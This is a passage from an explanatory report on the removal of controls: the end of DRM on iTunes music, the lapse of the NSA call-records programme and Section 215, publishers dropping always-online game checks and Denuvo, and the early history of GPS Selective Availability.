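Each term is an average of the logarithm of monthly online sales, so anything that raised every label's sales in the same proportion, such as the spread of iPods, cancels out. Zhang also adjusted for lasting differences between albums, time since release and each album's CD sales. The effect was 0.099, which means EMI's online sales were about 10 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been (*e*^0.099 − 1 ≈ 0.10).

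The gain varied widely among albums. Zhang grouped them by how many copies each sold in its first three years, and some of her groups overlap.

| Copies sold in first three years | Albums in group | Estimated change in online sales without DRM |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 346 | −8%, not statistically significant |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1,027 | −1%, not statistically significant |
| Fewer than 100,000 | 1,932 | +24% |
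| Fewer than 50,000 | 1,530 | +27% |
| Fewer than 25,000 | 1,177 | +30% |

The published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* gives a larger figure, 40 per cent, for the lower-selling albums and the same 10 per cent overall.

Zhang's explanation is that friends could now share songs, so people discovered music they had never heard on the radio. She tested this on artists such as Al Green, who had recorded for EMI and for another major label. EMI's change didn't cover his albums for the other label, so any rise in their sales would have to come from new listeners rather than from a more convenient file. Sales of the lower-selling albums of this kind rose by 19 to 27 per cent. But sales fell by about 19 per cent for those that had sold between 100,000 and a million copies, which discovery doesn't explain.

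The estimate is least certain for hits, which mattered most to the labels. Albums that had sold more than a million copies made up under a tenth of Zhang's sample but over 69 per cent of its sales. For these albums, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall in sales of about 32 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent, and Zhang warns that the true effect could have been large and negative. She estimates that EMI gained over $8 million in revenue, but that figure excludes albums that had sold more than 500,000 copies.

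There are other reasons for caution. EMI's unprotected songs had better sound and a higher price, and the protected versions stayed on sale beside them, so Zhang measured the effect of the whole offer rather than of removing DRM alone. The other labels were selling some albums without DRM on Amazon from late 2007, and she could not tell which ones. This probably made EMI's advantage look smaller than it was, though she also found a large rise before Amazon's store opened. Wragg told her that EMI's digital sales had risen by about 10 per cent, but the market was growing and his figure, unlike hers, did not compare EMI with other labels. She also had no data on piracy, so illegal copying could have risen faster than sales.

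*Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011) uses a mathematical model of consumers who choose between a CD, a legal download and a pirated copy. In the model, DRM burdens only the people who pay, because the pirated copy has no lock. Removing DRM makes the legal download more convenient and a closer substitute for the CD, which never had a lock. The two then compete harder and both become cheaper, so some people who would have pirated the music buy it instead. The labels do not necessarily benefit, because profits can fall along with piracy when prices drop, according to the university's announcement, *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011).

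The model shows that piracy can fall when DRM is removed, under the assumptions Vernik and her colleagues chose, but it cannot show that piracy did fall after 2007. Their mechanism also depends on a price cut, whereas EMI's unprotected songs, the first on iTunes, cost 30 per cent more than the protected ones. Cheaper 69-cent songs came two years later, along with more expensive hits. Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't think twice, it's all right*, likewise concluded that dropping DRM increases demand and people's willingness to pay, and that producers could gain from lower prices.

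The labels had given up DRM before this research appeared, so it cannot have persuaded them. Wragg's 10 per cent is the only one of these results that anyone in the industry could have known at the time.

### Songs already sold

Apple stopped putting FairPlay on new songs, but songs customers had already bought stayed locked unless they acted. At 30 cents a song, unlocking all six billion would have cost customers about $1.8 billion, if every song had qualified and nobody had used the cheaper album rate. Stone described a free workaround that had always been available, which was to burn the songs to a CD and copy them back to the computer, with some loss of sound quality.

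People who kept the protected files still relied on Apple to authorise their next computer. Apple gave no date for ending that support, but customers had reason to worry that it would end. In 2008 MSN Music, Wal-Mart and Yahoo had each tried to shut down the servers behind their protected songs, and each faced demands to keep the music available longer, according to Streaming Media.

A reader commenting on Geist (2009), *Apple Drops DRM For iTunes Music*, noted that Apple still put the buyer's email address in each unprotected file, which could help trace someone who shared it. The removal of DRM applied only to music that people bought outright. Subscription services still needed DRM, because otherwise a subscriber could stop paying and keep the songs.

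Legal protection for digital locks also remained in force. Since 1998, American law has imposed criminal penalties on people who supply tools made mainly for breaking them. The day after Apple's announcement, Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, wrote that the music industry was still campaigning for such laws while it gave up the locks.

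## What ended when Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed?

The NSA stopped collecting telephone records in August 2019, about seven months before Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act expired on 15 March 2020. The programme depended on that statute as well as a computer system, whereas Apple and the record labels could end copy protection by renegotiating a contract.

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks. Section 215 amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court, sitting mostly in secret, approves the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. FISA already let the government obtain records from four kinds of business, but only if it had specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 loosened both limits, as Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact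 of the FISA Provisions That Expired*, a legal guide for members of Congress. The government could now ask the court for "any tangible thing", and at first it only had to state that it wanted the material for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. A later amendment required reasonable grounds to believe that the material was relevant to the investigation.

Congress gave Section 215 a sunset clause, perhaps because of worries about civil liberties. It first set the provision to expire on 31 December 2005, then extended the deadline at least six times, once by only five weeks, to reach 1 June 2015. The same deadline came to cover two other powers, wiretaps that follow a target from phone to phone and surveillance of foreign terrorists with no known link to a group. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had not yet used the second power, but Congress still renewed it.

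### The bulk programme

The NSA began collecting Americans' call records in bulk soon after the September 2001 attacks, but the government did not start obtaining them through FISA court orders under Section 215 until 2006. "In bulk" means that the NSA took everybody's records and searched them later, starting from numbers it suspected. The records were metadata: the numbers at each end of a call and its date, time and duration, but not what the callers said. A single order to a company such as AT&T or Verizon could cover more than 100 million people, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

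The public learned of the programme in the summer of 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given to journalists. That December, a review group appointed by President Barack Obama concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" and should end, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, later told Congress. A month later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures, judged the programme more harshly. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised collection on this scale.

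The dispute over the programme held up the renewal of all three powers, and they expired on 1 June 2015. A day later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which extended the powers to December 2019 but banned bulk collection. Any request for records now needed a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, so the government could no longer ask for everything from one state, one postcode or one telephone company.

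The ban took effect after a transition period, during which the FISA court let the NSA resume bulk collection. The agency stopped on 28 November 2015. It kept the records it already had only because people suing the government over the programme might need them as evidence. A court order forbade any other use and required the NSA to destroy the records promptly once the duty to preserve them ended.

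This first ending fits Higgs's account of retrenchment quite well. Critics used the leverage from a one-day lapse to obtain a narrower law. The government gave up the universal database but could still collect call records under a power it did not have in 2001.

### Records one and two contacts away

Under the new programme, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a FISA court order to request them. The court required a reasonable suspicion, supported by facts the NSA could state, that a telephone number was linked to a foreign power engaged in international terrorism. An order lasted up to 180 days.

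Suppose the court approved the number of a suspect, Alice. The phone companies returned records of her calls, including one to Bob. The NSA then submitted Bob's number, and the companies returned records of his calls, including one to Charles. Bob was one contact away from Alice, and Charles was two. Charles's number was now in the NSA's files, even though he had never spoken to Alice and nobody suspected him or Bob of anything. The records could include the identifying numbers of mobile phones and their SIM cards, but not names, addresses, locations or the content of calls.

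The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes yearly figures. ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* for 2018 includes a small worked example of the counting. A target's phone connects directly or through one intermediary to six other phones, with 500 calls on each of the six links. Each call can produce two records, one for each end, so the total is:

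6 links × 500 calls × 2 records = 6,000 records

That is one order, one target, seven phone numbers and 6,000 records. The actual totals were far larger.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Estimated targets | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| Call records received | 151,230,968 | 534,396,285 | 434,238,543 |

FCW, a magazine about government technology, reported that the government collected 434 million records in 2018 by targeting 11 people. That overstates the yield of each target, because the total includes records from orders that the court approved in 2017 and that were still running. The NSA also counted duplicates, such as records of the same call from two companies.

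The number of phones is a better guide to how many people the programme reached. The NSA could count them only from 23 May 2018. POGO put the number at more than 19 million and estimated an average of at least 484,313 per target, which implies about 40 targets. Dividing by all 51 targets from the two years would bring the average nearer to 380,000. If every phone had *n* contacts and none overlapped, a target would lead to *n* + *n*² other phones. Even at the lower average, each phone would need more than 600 contacts, which is implausible for most people. Businesses and automated marketing calls probably account for much of the total. If a telemarketer calls a suspect, the thousands of strangers it has also called are two contacts away from that suspect.

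### Why the NSA stopped

In early 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data some companies were sending. The agency had received records it had no authority to hold, and it couldn't separate them from the rest. On 23 May it began deleting every call record it had acquired under the new programme since 2015, and it told the public on 28 June. The NSA then reviewed its intelligence reports to check that they used properly obtained records, resent the approved numbers to the companies and started rebuilding the collection.

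ODNI stated that the NSA had dealt with the root cause. But errors recurred despite the agency's considerable effort to prevent them, according to a statement by Board members printed with the February 2020 PCLOB report. Newspapers reported in March 2019 that the NSA was considering ending the programme. In August it suspended the programme and deleted the call records again.

According to the Board's public report, which covers the programme from its start, the collection cost more than $100 million over the three years it operated and led to 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million for each. The FBI received these reports and found them largely redundant. Board members noted in a statement in the report that the FBI had only twice learned something from the programme that it had not obtained elsewhere. In one case it checked a person and took no further action, and in the other it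 opened an investigation.

Counting reports may undervalue a programme of this kind. The same members accepted that collecting metadata might not produce as many reports as collecting the content of communications. An agency may also find it useful to learn that a suspect has no worrying contacts, which need not lead to a report. But the members added that the government itself had noted the programme's limited relative value, so the low number of reports is not only a result of how critics counted.

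Changes in technology had also reduced what call records could show. Another statement in the PCLOB report described terrorist groups moving from ordinary telephone calls to newer, more secure ways of communicating, and cited research linking the move to Snowden's disclosures. If that research is right, the disclosures damaged the programme both by turning the public against it and by warning the people it was meant to find.

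The NSA paid for the system, corrected its errors and answered to the court when it broke the rules. It also had the authority to stop without the agreement of any company or member of Congress, although the decision was easier because Congress was due to reconsider the law within months. The NSA switched off a programme that had collected more than a billion records.

According to FCW, the administration asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, even though senior members of both parties wanted the call-records programme to end. An agency loses nothing by keeping a power it has stopped using, and it might want to use that power again.

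### How the law expired

The USA FREEDOM Act had moved the deadline to December 2019. Late that year Congress extended it to 15 March 2020 in a temporary government funding measure. Few members wanted to save the call-records programme, but FCW noted that support for the other expiring powers remained strong.

On 11 March the House of Representatives voted 278 to 136 for a bill that would have renewed the expiring provisions. The bill would have ended the authority to collect call records, which the NSA had already stopped using. It would also have forbidden the government to use Section 215 to collect location data from mobile phones, or anything else that would normally require a warrant in a criminal case.

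The Senate did not pass the bill before the deadline, so the three powers expired on 15 March. On 14 May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. The main change gave outside lawyers a larger role in arguing for privacy before the FISA court. The House then had to accept the Senate's version or negotiate a common one.

By then some members opposed the bill because they thought it did too little for privacy, while the Justice Department argued that the Senate's changes would weaken its investigations. President Donald Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, wrote on Twitter on 27 May that he would veto it. House leaders cancelled the planned vote. According to Liu, the House asked the Senate for a conference on 1 June, and the bill went no further.

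Majorities in both chambers of Congress had voted to renew most of what expired. If Section 215 had been permanent, it would have stayed in force despite the same disagreement.

In both 2015 and 2020, the law expired before Congress had agreed on terms, but in June 2015 one bill had enough support to pass the next day. In 2020 Congress was under less pressure to settle because the controversial programme had already stopped and the government could go on using Section 215 in older cases.

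### The savings clause and the older power

A savings clause in the Patriot Act's renewal law keeps Section 215 in force for investigations that began before 15 March 2020 and for offences that began or occurred before that date. For example, the government could still use Section 215 in a new investigation of someone who took part in terrorism in 2019. The exception may shrink slowly, because investigations of terrorist groups and foreign intelligence services can last for many years.

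For everything else, FISA returned to its wording of 25 October 2001. The government can obtain records only from common carriers, storage facilities, vehicle rental companies and places of public accommodation such as hotels. It must again have specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) explains that "common carriers" here means businesses such as airlines and bus companies, not telephone companies.

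The yearly counts cover ordinary orders for records and exclude the call-records programme. The 2019 to 2021 counts come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2022). Identifiers include phone numbers and email addresses, including those of people who had only been in contact with a target.

| Year | Court orders for records | Identifiers obtained (estimate) |
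|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 84 | 125,354 |
| 2017 | 77 | 87,834 |
| 2018 | 56 | 214,860 |
| 2019 | 61 | 66,719 |
| 2020 | 28 | 7,654 |
| 2021 | 11 | 23,157 |
| 2023 | 6 | 5,421 |
| 2024 | 8 | 63,260 |
| 2025 | 3 | 268,369 |

Orders for records fell by more than half in the year of the lapse and kept falling, but the lapse may not be the only reason, because the government was using FISA less in general. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania found that orders for surveillance and physical searches, which did not depend on Section 215, fell 64 per cent, from 1,184 in 2018 to 430 in 2021. Orders for records fell 80 per cent over the same period. The difference is a rough indication of how much the lapse added to the decline, though the numbers are small and the pandemic may have affected the two kinds of order differently.

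All 17 orders from 2023 to 2025 appear to have relied on the savings clause, since ODNI identified no orders in new investigations. The government seems not to have used the narrower 2001 power that came back into force, but it still obtains a few orders a year under the expired one.

The three orders in 2025 yielded more identifiers than the 84 in 2016. The number of identifiers depends heavily on what an order asks for, since a purchase receipt may contain none that can be counted and a company's electronic logs may contain thousands. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that two of the three applications did not specify a person, an account or a personal device. The law allows other specific terms, such as an address. The number of orders is therefore a fair measure of how often the government uses the power but a poor measure of how many people it affects.

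The same letter, dated 29 April 2026, confirmed that Section 215 was still lapsed except for cases covered by the savings clause. The government would need a new statute to use it in other cases.

### What agencies use instead

The most obvious substitute is the national security letter, which lets the FBI demand certain records without going to a court if it considers them relevant to a national security investigation. The letters cover telephone bills and subscriber details, financial records and credit reports. The statutes that authorize them did not expire in 2020. A letter cannot obtain the wide range of material that Section 215 covered, but it can obtain records of a particular person's calls.

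The Department of Justice counted 7,519 requests in 2025 for information about people it classes as US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents. Another 14,004 requests concerned other people, and 7,680 sought only subscriber details. The total was 29,203, compared with three court orders for records. It was lower than in either of the two previous years, so the FBI does not seem to have made up for the savings clause's shrinking reach by sending more letters.

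Another part of FISA lets the court authorise the government to record the numbers on a phone's future incoming and outgoing calls. This power did not lapse either, but the government hardly uses it. Orders fell from 34 in 2018 to none in 2023, with one each in 2024 and 2025. Agencies can also use ordinary subpoenas in criminal cases, and Section 702 of FISA, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad and also captures their communications with Americans.

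Agencies also buy data from companies willing to sell it, so they don't need a law like Section 215 to obtain it. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data. Its staff had searched the data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years, and the agency did not think it needed a warrant for data it had bought. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter from the NSA's director confirming that the NSA bought records of Americans' internet traffic, though not its content. The House voted in April 2024 to stop the government buying such data without a court's approval, but the bill did not become law.

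These purchases reduce what the lapse achieved for privacy. The House's bill of March 2020 would have barred the use of Section 215 to obtain location data, but that limit would not have applied to purchases. The purchases do not, however, replace what the NSA stopped collecting in 2019. The Defense Intelligence Agency was already buying location data before Section 215 lapsed, and neither agency told Wyden that it was buying telephone call records.

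Ordinary policing has a closer match for the call-records programme. In November 2023 Wyden complained to the attorney general about a scheme, originally named Hemisphere, in which the White House's drug-policy office pays for police to have AT&T search its call records. The searches can extend to the contacts of a suspect's contacts. The scheme was not created to replace the NSA's programme, since it was already running in 2013 and is meant for investigating crime rather than gathering foreign intelligence. But it means that government continued to use the method after the NSA gave it up.

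### By decision and by deadlock

The call-records programme is the strongest example of a removal. The NSA switched it off, deleted the data and has reported no new records since. No other part of the government openly took over the task. The programme would probably have ended in 2020 even if the parties had agreed, because the House bill that would have renewed the other powers abolished this one.

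The wider power to demand records was removed only for new cases, and Congress did not decide to remove it. The savings clause has kept it available for older matters for more than six years. Even in 2016 the court issued only 84 ordinary orders, so agencies had less reason to fight for the power's return than if they had used it every day.

Higgs's distinction between spending and authority applies here, because the NSA willingly gave up a system that had cost it over $100 million and produced two unique leads, while the administration tried to keep the authority to run it. The administration lost that authority because of an expiry date that Congress had written into the law in 2001 and repeatedly extended. The NSA's decision did not require anyone to alter a telephone. The phone companies make call records for their own billing, and they kept making them after the NSA stopped requesting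 them.

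## Why did game publishers give up always-online checks?

A game publisher often has to change software on players' computers to end a check on them, whereas the NSA never had to alter telephones. Between 2011 and 2014, Ubisoft, Microsoft and Electronic Arts (EA) withdrew such checks, or plans for them, after customers complained.

When one person plays alone, the game can do all its work on that person's machine. An always-online check makes it contact the publisher's server anyway, to confirm that the player bought it. Under Ubisoft's version, a game would not start without a connection and stopped at once if the connection dropped, often losing the player's progress, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft Scrapping Always-On DRM For PC Games*. One-time activation needs the server only when the player installs the game. Both methods confirm the purchase, but an always-online check leaves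 the buyer dependent on the publisher's server for as long as they play. (Games that exist only online, whose players have campaigned against publishers shutting them down, are a different matter.)

### Ubisoft's gradual retreat

The French publisher Ubisoft introduced its always-online check in early 2010, and the servers soon failed. *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable* (Martin, 2010) reported on 8 March that buyers of Assassin's Creed II and Silent Hunter 5 had been unable to play for about ten hours. Ubisoft said an attack had limited service for six and a half hours and affected only 5 per cent of players, according to MCV's *Ubisoft DRM outage due to attack*. Even at 5 per cent, thousands of people could not play, according to TechRadar's *Ubisoft apologises after DRM server fail*.

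In January 2011 Ubisoft confirmed that it had removed the requirement for a permanent connection from a few games already on sale, including Assassin's Creed II (Engadget, *Ubisoft relaxes its 'always on' internet PC game DRM*, 2011). These games still contacted the server at each launch, but a lost connection no longer interrupted play. The Settlers VII kept the full check (GameSpot, *Ubisoft relaxes DRM on select titles*), and Ubisoft said it might still use the check in new games (MCV, *Ubi frees key titles from always-on DRM*).

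Ubisoft announced the end of the policy only in September 2012, in an interview with the games website Rock Paper Shotgun, *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012). Stephanie Perotti, the company's worldwide director for online games, said that since June 2011 all its PC games had needed only a single activation. But Engadget's *Ubisoft doing away with 'always-on' DRM* (2012) pointed out that From Dust and Driver: San Francisco came out after June 2011 with the check, and that Ubisoft removed it from both after complaints. Ubisoft therefore removed the check from some games after release and left it out of later ones.

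Perotti gave customer feedback as the reason, and repeated it when asked about regrets. In July 2011 Ubisoft had called the check a success, saying it had clearly reduced piracy. Perotti called that statement unfortunate and would not comment on the data, which the company treated as confidential. Two weeks before the interview, Ubisoft's chief executive had said that 93 to 95 per cent of the copies of its PC games were pirated. Perotti said that such rates applied only to some popular games and varied by territory. Even an accurate piracy rate would not show how much revenue a publisher lost, because that depends on how many pirates would have paid if they had found no free copy.

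Ubisoft's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company itself and leaves out what the check cost or earned. PC games brought in only 7 per cent of Ubisoft's revenue in its last full financial year, so the company was annoying customers to protect a small part of its business. Critics had spent years asking for evidence that the check increased sales. If Ubisoft had good evidence, it had a strong reason to publish at least a summary.

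Ubisoft kept one-time activation, which could also cause problems. Earlier in 2012, players of a game in its Anno series found that changing a graphics card used up one of their three activations. Ubisoft corrected this, and Perotti promised that buyers of Assassin's Creed III could activate it on as many machines as they liked.

### Microsoft's reversal before launch

Microsoft planned a less demanding check for the Xbox One, a games console due later in 2013. Its executive Phil Harrison said the console would have to connect once every 24 hours, even for single-player games, according to Kotaku Australia's *Xbox One Does Require Internet Connection, Can’t Play Offline Forever*. In their business-school case on the episode, Roese and Meagher trace the anger to a website's report on 4 April that the console would need a connection, and write that dismissive remarks by Don Mattrick, who ran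 Microsoft's games business, made the reaction worse.

On 19 June, four weeks after unveiling the console, Microsoft dropped the requirement. Mattrick announced that after a one-time set-up, owners could play games on disc without ever connecting again, and could lend and resell the discs freely (Xbox, 2013). In exchange, Microsoft withdrew some of the sharing features it had promised. Owners could not share or resell downloaded games, and they had to keep the disc in the console while playing a game from it. Requiring the disc served much of the purpose of the daily check, because each copy could run on only one console at a time.

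Microsoft abandoned the check before anyone owned an Xbox One. Mattrick credited customers' feedback for the decision, and Gaudiosi (2013), in *Microsoft Xbox the damage has been done*, attributed it to fierce online criticism. Microsoft had good reason to listen before the launch, when everyone who complained could still refuse to buy. Xbox 360 owners could also wait, since their console already let them play offline.

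### SimCity's year online

EA released SimCity, a city-building game from its Maxis studio, in March 2013. The game required an internet connection even for people who played alone, and server problems kept buyers out at launch, according to The Next Web.

Maxis defended the requirement as part of the game's design. In *SimCity Update*, Lucy Bradshaw, who headed the studio, wrote that the servers kept neighbouring cities up to date, ran a shared market, stored saved games and checked that saved cities were genuine. She denied that the connection was a hidden way to control players. She acknowledged that the studio could have built a limited offline mode but had rejected the idea because it did not fit its vision. According to TweakTown's *Maxis insider says always-on for SimCity isn't entirely necessary*, an unnamed Maxis developer had told reporters that the servers did none of the calculations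 for the non-social parts of the game, and that a single-player mode would not take much effort.

The studio's engineers later gave a very different estimate. Fox (2014) wrote in *Engineering SimCity for Offline Play* that the work, which began in August 2013, would take more than six and a half months. His team moved the code that linked cities off the servers and onto the player's computer, translating it into another programming language. They also rewrote the code for saving cities and made the calculations efficient enough for slower computers. Somebody outside the studio had removed the game's "time check" soon after launch, but the altered game could not save a city or connect it to its neighbours.

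These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The anonymous developer was describing the non-social parts of the game, whereas Fox's team also had to reproduce the links between cities. Bradshaw's admission suggests that a mode with a single isolated city might have been ready much sooner. Fox had an interest in explaining why players had waited so long, and nobody outside the company could check his figure.

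EA released the offline mode on 18 March 2014 (Cork, *SimCity Going Off The Grid*, 2014). Every owner received it as a free update and could still choose to play online (EA, *Offline Play Is Here For SimCity*, 2014). Switching off the always-online check was probably expensive. EA earned nothing directly from the update, so any return had to come from new buyers or a better reputation. The company again gave player feedback as its reason. High removal costs, which are supposed to keep a control in place, only delayed the removal in this case.

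### How much protection earns, and for how long

Publishers could have judged these complaints better if they had known how much revenue their protection saved. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated this for a different product, Denuvo, in *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, in the journal Entertainment Computing. Publishers buy Denuvo to prevent cracks, which are versions of a game's program that outsiders have altered to run without payment.

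Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Most publishers do not release sales figures, so he estimated changes in revenue from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He found nothing about a game, such as its price or user ratings, that predicted how soon it would be cracked, so he could treat the timing as largely random and attribute a fall in revenue after a crack to the crack itself rather than to a weakness in the game.

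A crack reduced revenue by about 19 per cent in each week that followed. The effect on a game's total revenue depended on when the crack appeared. It was about 20 per cent for a crack in the week of release, 5 per cent after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss fades because most games earn their money early:

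loss of total revenue ≈ 19% × share of total revenue still to come

A 5 per cent loss at six weeks implies that about a quarter of the game's revenue is still to come (5 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.26). By the twelfth week, there is hardly any revenue left for piracy to reduce. Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that there is "little justification" for using Denuvo for more than three months.

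The estimates rest on reviews and player numbers, which may not track sales. Cracking groups also choose their targets, so the timing of cracks may be less random than it looks. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so comparing early cracks with late ones cannot show how many people refuse to buy protected games at all. Volckmann's figures are still better evidence than the publishers' statements about piracy, because he described his data and method.

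### When removing Denuvo pays

The price of Denuvo also affects when a publisher should remove it. TechSpot described what appears to be a leaked contract with the developer Crytek for a new version of its game Crysis. Crytek would pay €140,000 for the first twelve months of sales, then €2,000 for each further month it kept the protection. It would owe another €60,000 if sales reached 500,000 copies.

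Suppose a game on these terms will earn €5 million in total. A crack in the first week would cost the publisher about €1 million and a crack after six weeks about €250,000, so €140,000 is a reasonable price for a good chance of avoiding either loss. After three months the protection saves very little, but the publisher has already paid for the year and would not get any of the fee back by removing it. Removing it then is profitable only if it attracts more buyers than piracy takes away.

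Removal also saves €2,000 a month from the thirteenth month. The table assumes that a crack would appear as soon as the publisher removed Denuvo and would still reduce sales by 19 per cent.

| Monthly sales after the first year | Sales that Denuvo protects | Monthly fee | Gain or loss from keeping Denuvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €950 | €2,000 | −€1,050 |
| €10,000 | €1,900 | €2,000 | −€100 |
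| €50,000 | €9,500 | €2,000 | +€7,500 |

The publisher breaks even at about €10,500 a month. This rises to about €14,300 if removing Denuvo would also bring in 5 per cent more sales from people who dislike it. If a working crack is already available, the publisher gets almost no protection for its fee.

The example is consistent with what publishers do, but it comes from one contract, and others may have different terms. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix remove Denuvo some months after launch, according to TechSpot. Most publishers that remove it do so after about a year, according to KitGuru. That is later than Volckmann recommends, but about when a twelve-month fee would encourage them to remove it. Capcom kept it in Resident Evil Village for two years, until April 2023, according to PCGamesN's *Why are PC developers removing Denuvo from their games?*.

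After Denuvo's anti-piracy software was removed from the game Doom, a Denuvo representative said that publishers were free to remove it once it had protected the initial sales period, according to Kotaku's *Denuvo explains why Doom dropped their anti-piracy tech*. He denied a rumour that publishers could get a refund if the software was cracked early.

A publisher that removes Denuvo from a game people already own switches off the control for that game, but has not necessarily rejected it. It can put Denuvo on its next game, when the most valuable weeks of sales begin again. Ubisoft's retreat went further because it also changed the policy for new games.

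Buyers' dislike can still affect whether a publisher adopts a control in the first place. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Denuvo respond to their rep for tanking games*, a Denuvo representative said he could imagine developers avoiding the software for fear of a hostile reaction from players. According to Denuvo's product manager, Bandai Namco applied Denuvo to the wrong part of Tekken 7's program, which slowed the game, and later removed it. Tekken 8 did not use Denuvo, though PCGamesN could not confirm that the earlier trouble was the reason.

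## Why did the United States stop degrading the civilian GPS signal?

The US government could have restored Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, after turning it off in May 2000. Similarly, a publisher that removes Denuvo from one game can put it on the next.

### How the error worked

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and works out its distance from the satellite:

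distance = speed of light × travel time

The receiver can calculate where it is from its distances to four satellites. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the measured distance to that satellite is wrong by about 30 metres.

Selective Availability introduced such mistakes on purpose. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the satellites varied the time on their clocks and could also broadcast false data about their orbits. Military receivers held encryption keys that let them cancel both errors. Civilian users could not quickly average the error away, because it kept changing.

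The designers of GPS had not expected to need to degrade the civilian signal. They thought it would be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10, but tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap. In the late 1970s a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon first chose 500 metres, then announced in June 1983 that it would allow 100, meaning that about 95 per cent of readings would fall within 100 metres of the true position. It began degrading the signal in March 1990.

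The actual error was often smaller. The National Geodetic Survey, a government mapping agency, compared readings at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, from a day just before the degradation ended and a day just after. The radius containing 95 per cent of the readings shrank from 45.0 metres to 6.3, about a sevenfold improvement, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The station's receiver used two GPS frequencies to cancel signal delays in the upper atmosphere, so ordinary civilian receivers were less accurate. Officials predicted that their error would fall from 100 metres to 20, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. That is a fivefold improvement, half the "up to ten times" in Clinton's announcement, though officials expected many users to do better.

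### A control that hampered its owner

The Pentagon set the error to zero in September 1990, six months after turning it on, as American forces prepared for war with Iraq. It did so because the coalition had too few military receivers and its troops carried civilian ones, according to *Understanding Selective Availability (SA)* (2008), a post on a GPS blog. The setting applied worldwide, so Iraq could receive the same accurate signal. The error was meant to give American forces an advantage in war, but in its first war they were better off without it. The Pentagon restored the error on 1 July 1991, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. It also set the error to zero for the first operations in Haiti.

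Meanwhile, civilians found a way around the error. In differential GPS, a ground station whose exact position is known compares its true distance from each satellite with the distance the signal implies. If the true distance is 20,000,000 metres and the signal implies 20,000,060, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres, and a nearby ship subtracts 60 metres from its own measurement to that satellite. This works because an error in a satellite's clock affects both receivers equally. Differential GPS gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres, even while the Pentagon was degrading the signal.

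Some of these stations belonged to the government. The Coast Guard ran a network for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing systems for aircraft. Eugene Conti, an assistant secretary of transportation, said in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that his department was spending $100 million to $120 million that year on such systems. Part of this money went to correcting the errors that another part of the government was adding to the signal through Selective Availability. The rest would have been needed anyway, because pilots needed more accuracy than even an undegraded signal could provide, and the stations also warned users of faulty signals.

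### Outside reviews and the promise of 1996

Congress ordered an independent study of GPS, and in May 1995 the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council published their two expert panels' joint summary, *The Global Positioning System*. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, chaired one panel, and Laurence Adams, a former president of the arms manufacturer Martin Marietta, chaired the other. The panels concluded that differential GPS had already made the deliberate error significantly less effective and that GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, would weaken its effect further. The error also made foreign governments reluctant to rely on GPS and encouraged talk of alternatives.

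The panels wrote that the Pentagon had tended to use the error "as a crutch" and should instead prepare to deny navigation signals to an enemy in wartime. They recommended setting the error to zero immediately while temporarily keeping the option to restore it. The government followed this advice, but took five years to switch the error off and another seven to decide that future satellites would not need the ability to add it.

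Congress put more pressure on the Pentagon with a defence law of 10 February 1996, which prohibited the use of Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the defence secretary gave Congress a plan for improving GPS, according to Justia's *Access to Global Positioning System*. The plan had to include ways to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians, include receivers that could better resist jamming, and set dates for both, according to UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*. The Pentagon kept using Selective Availability for four more years, so it presumably submitted a plan.

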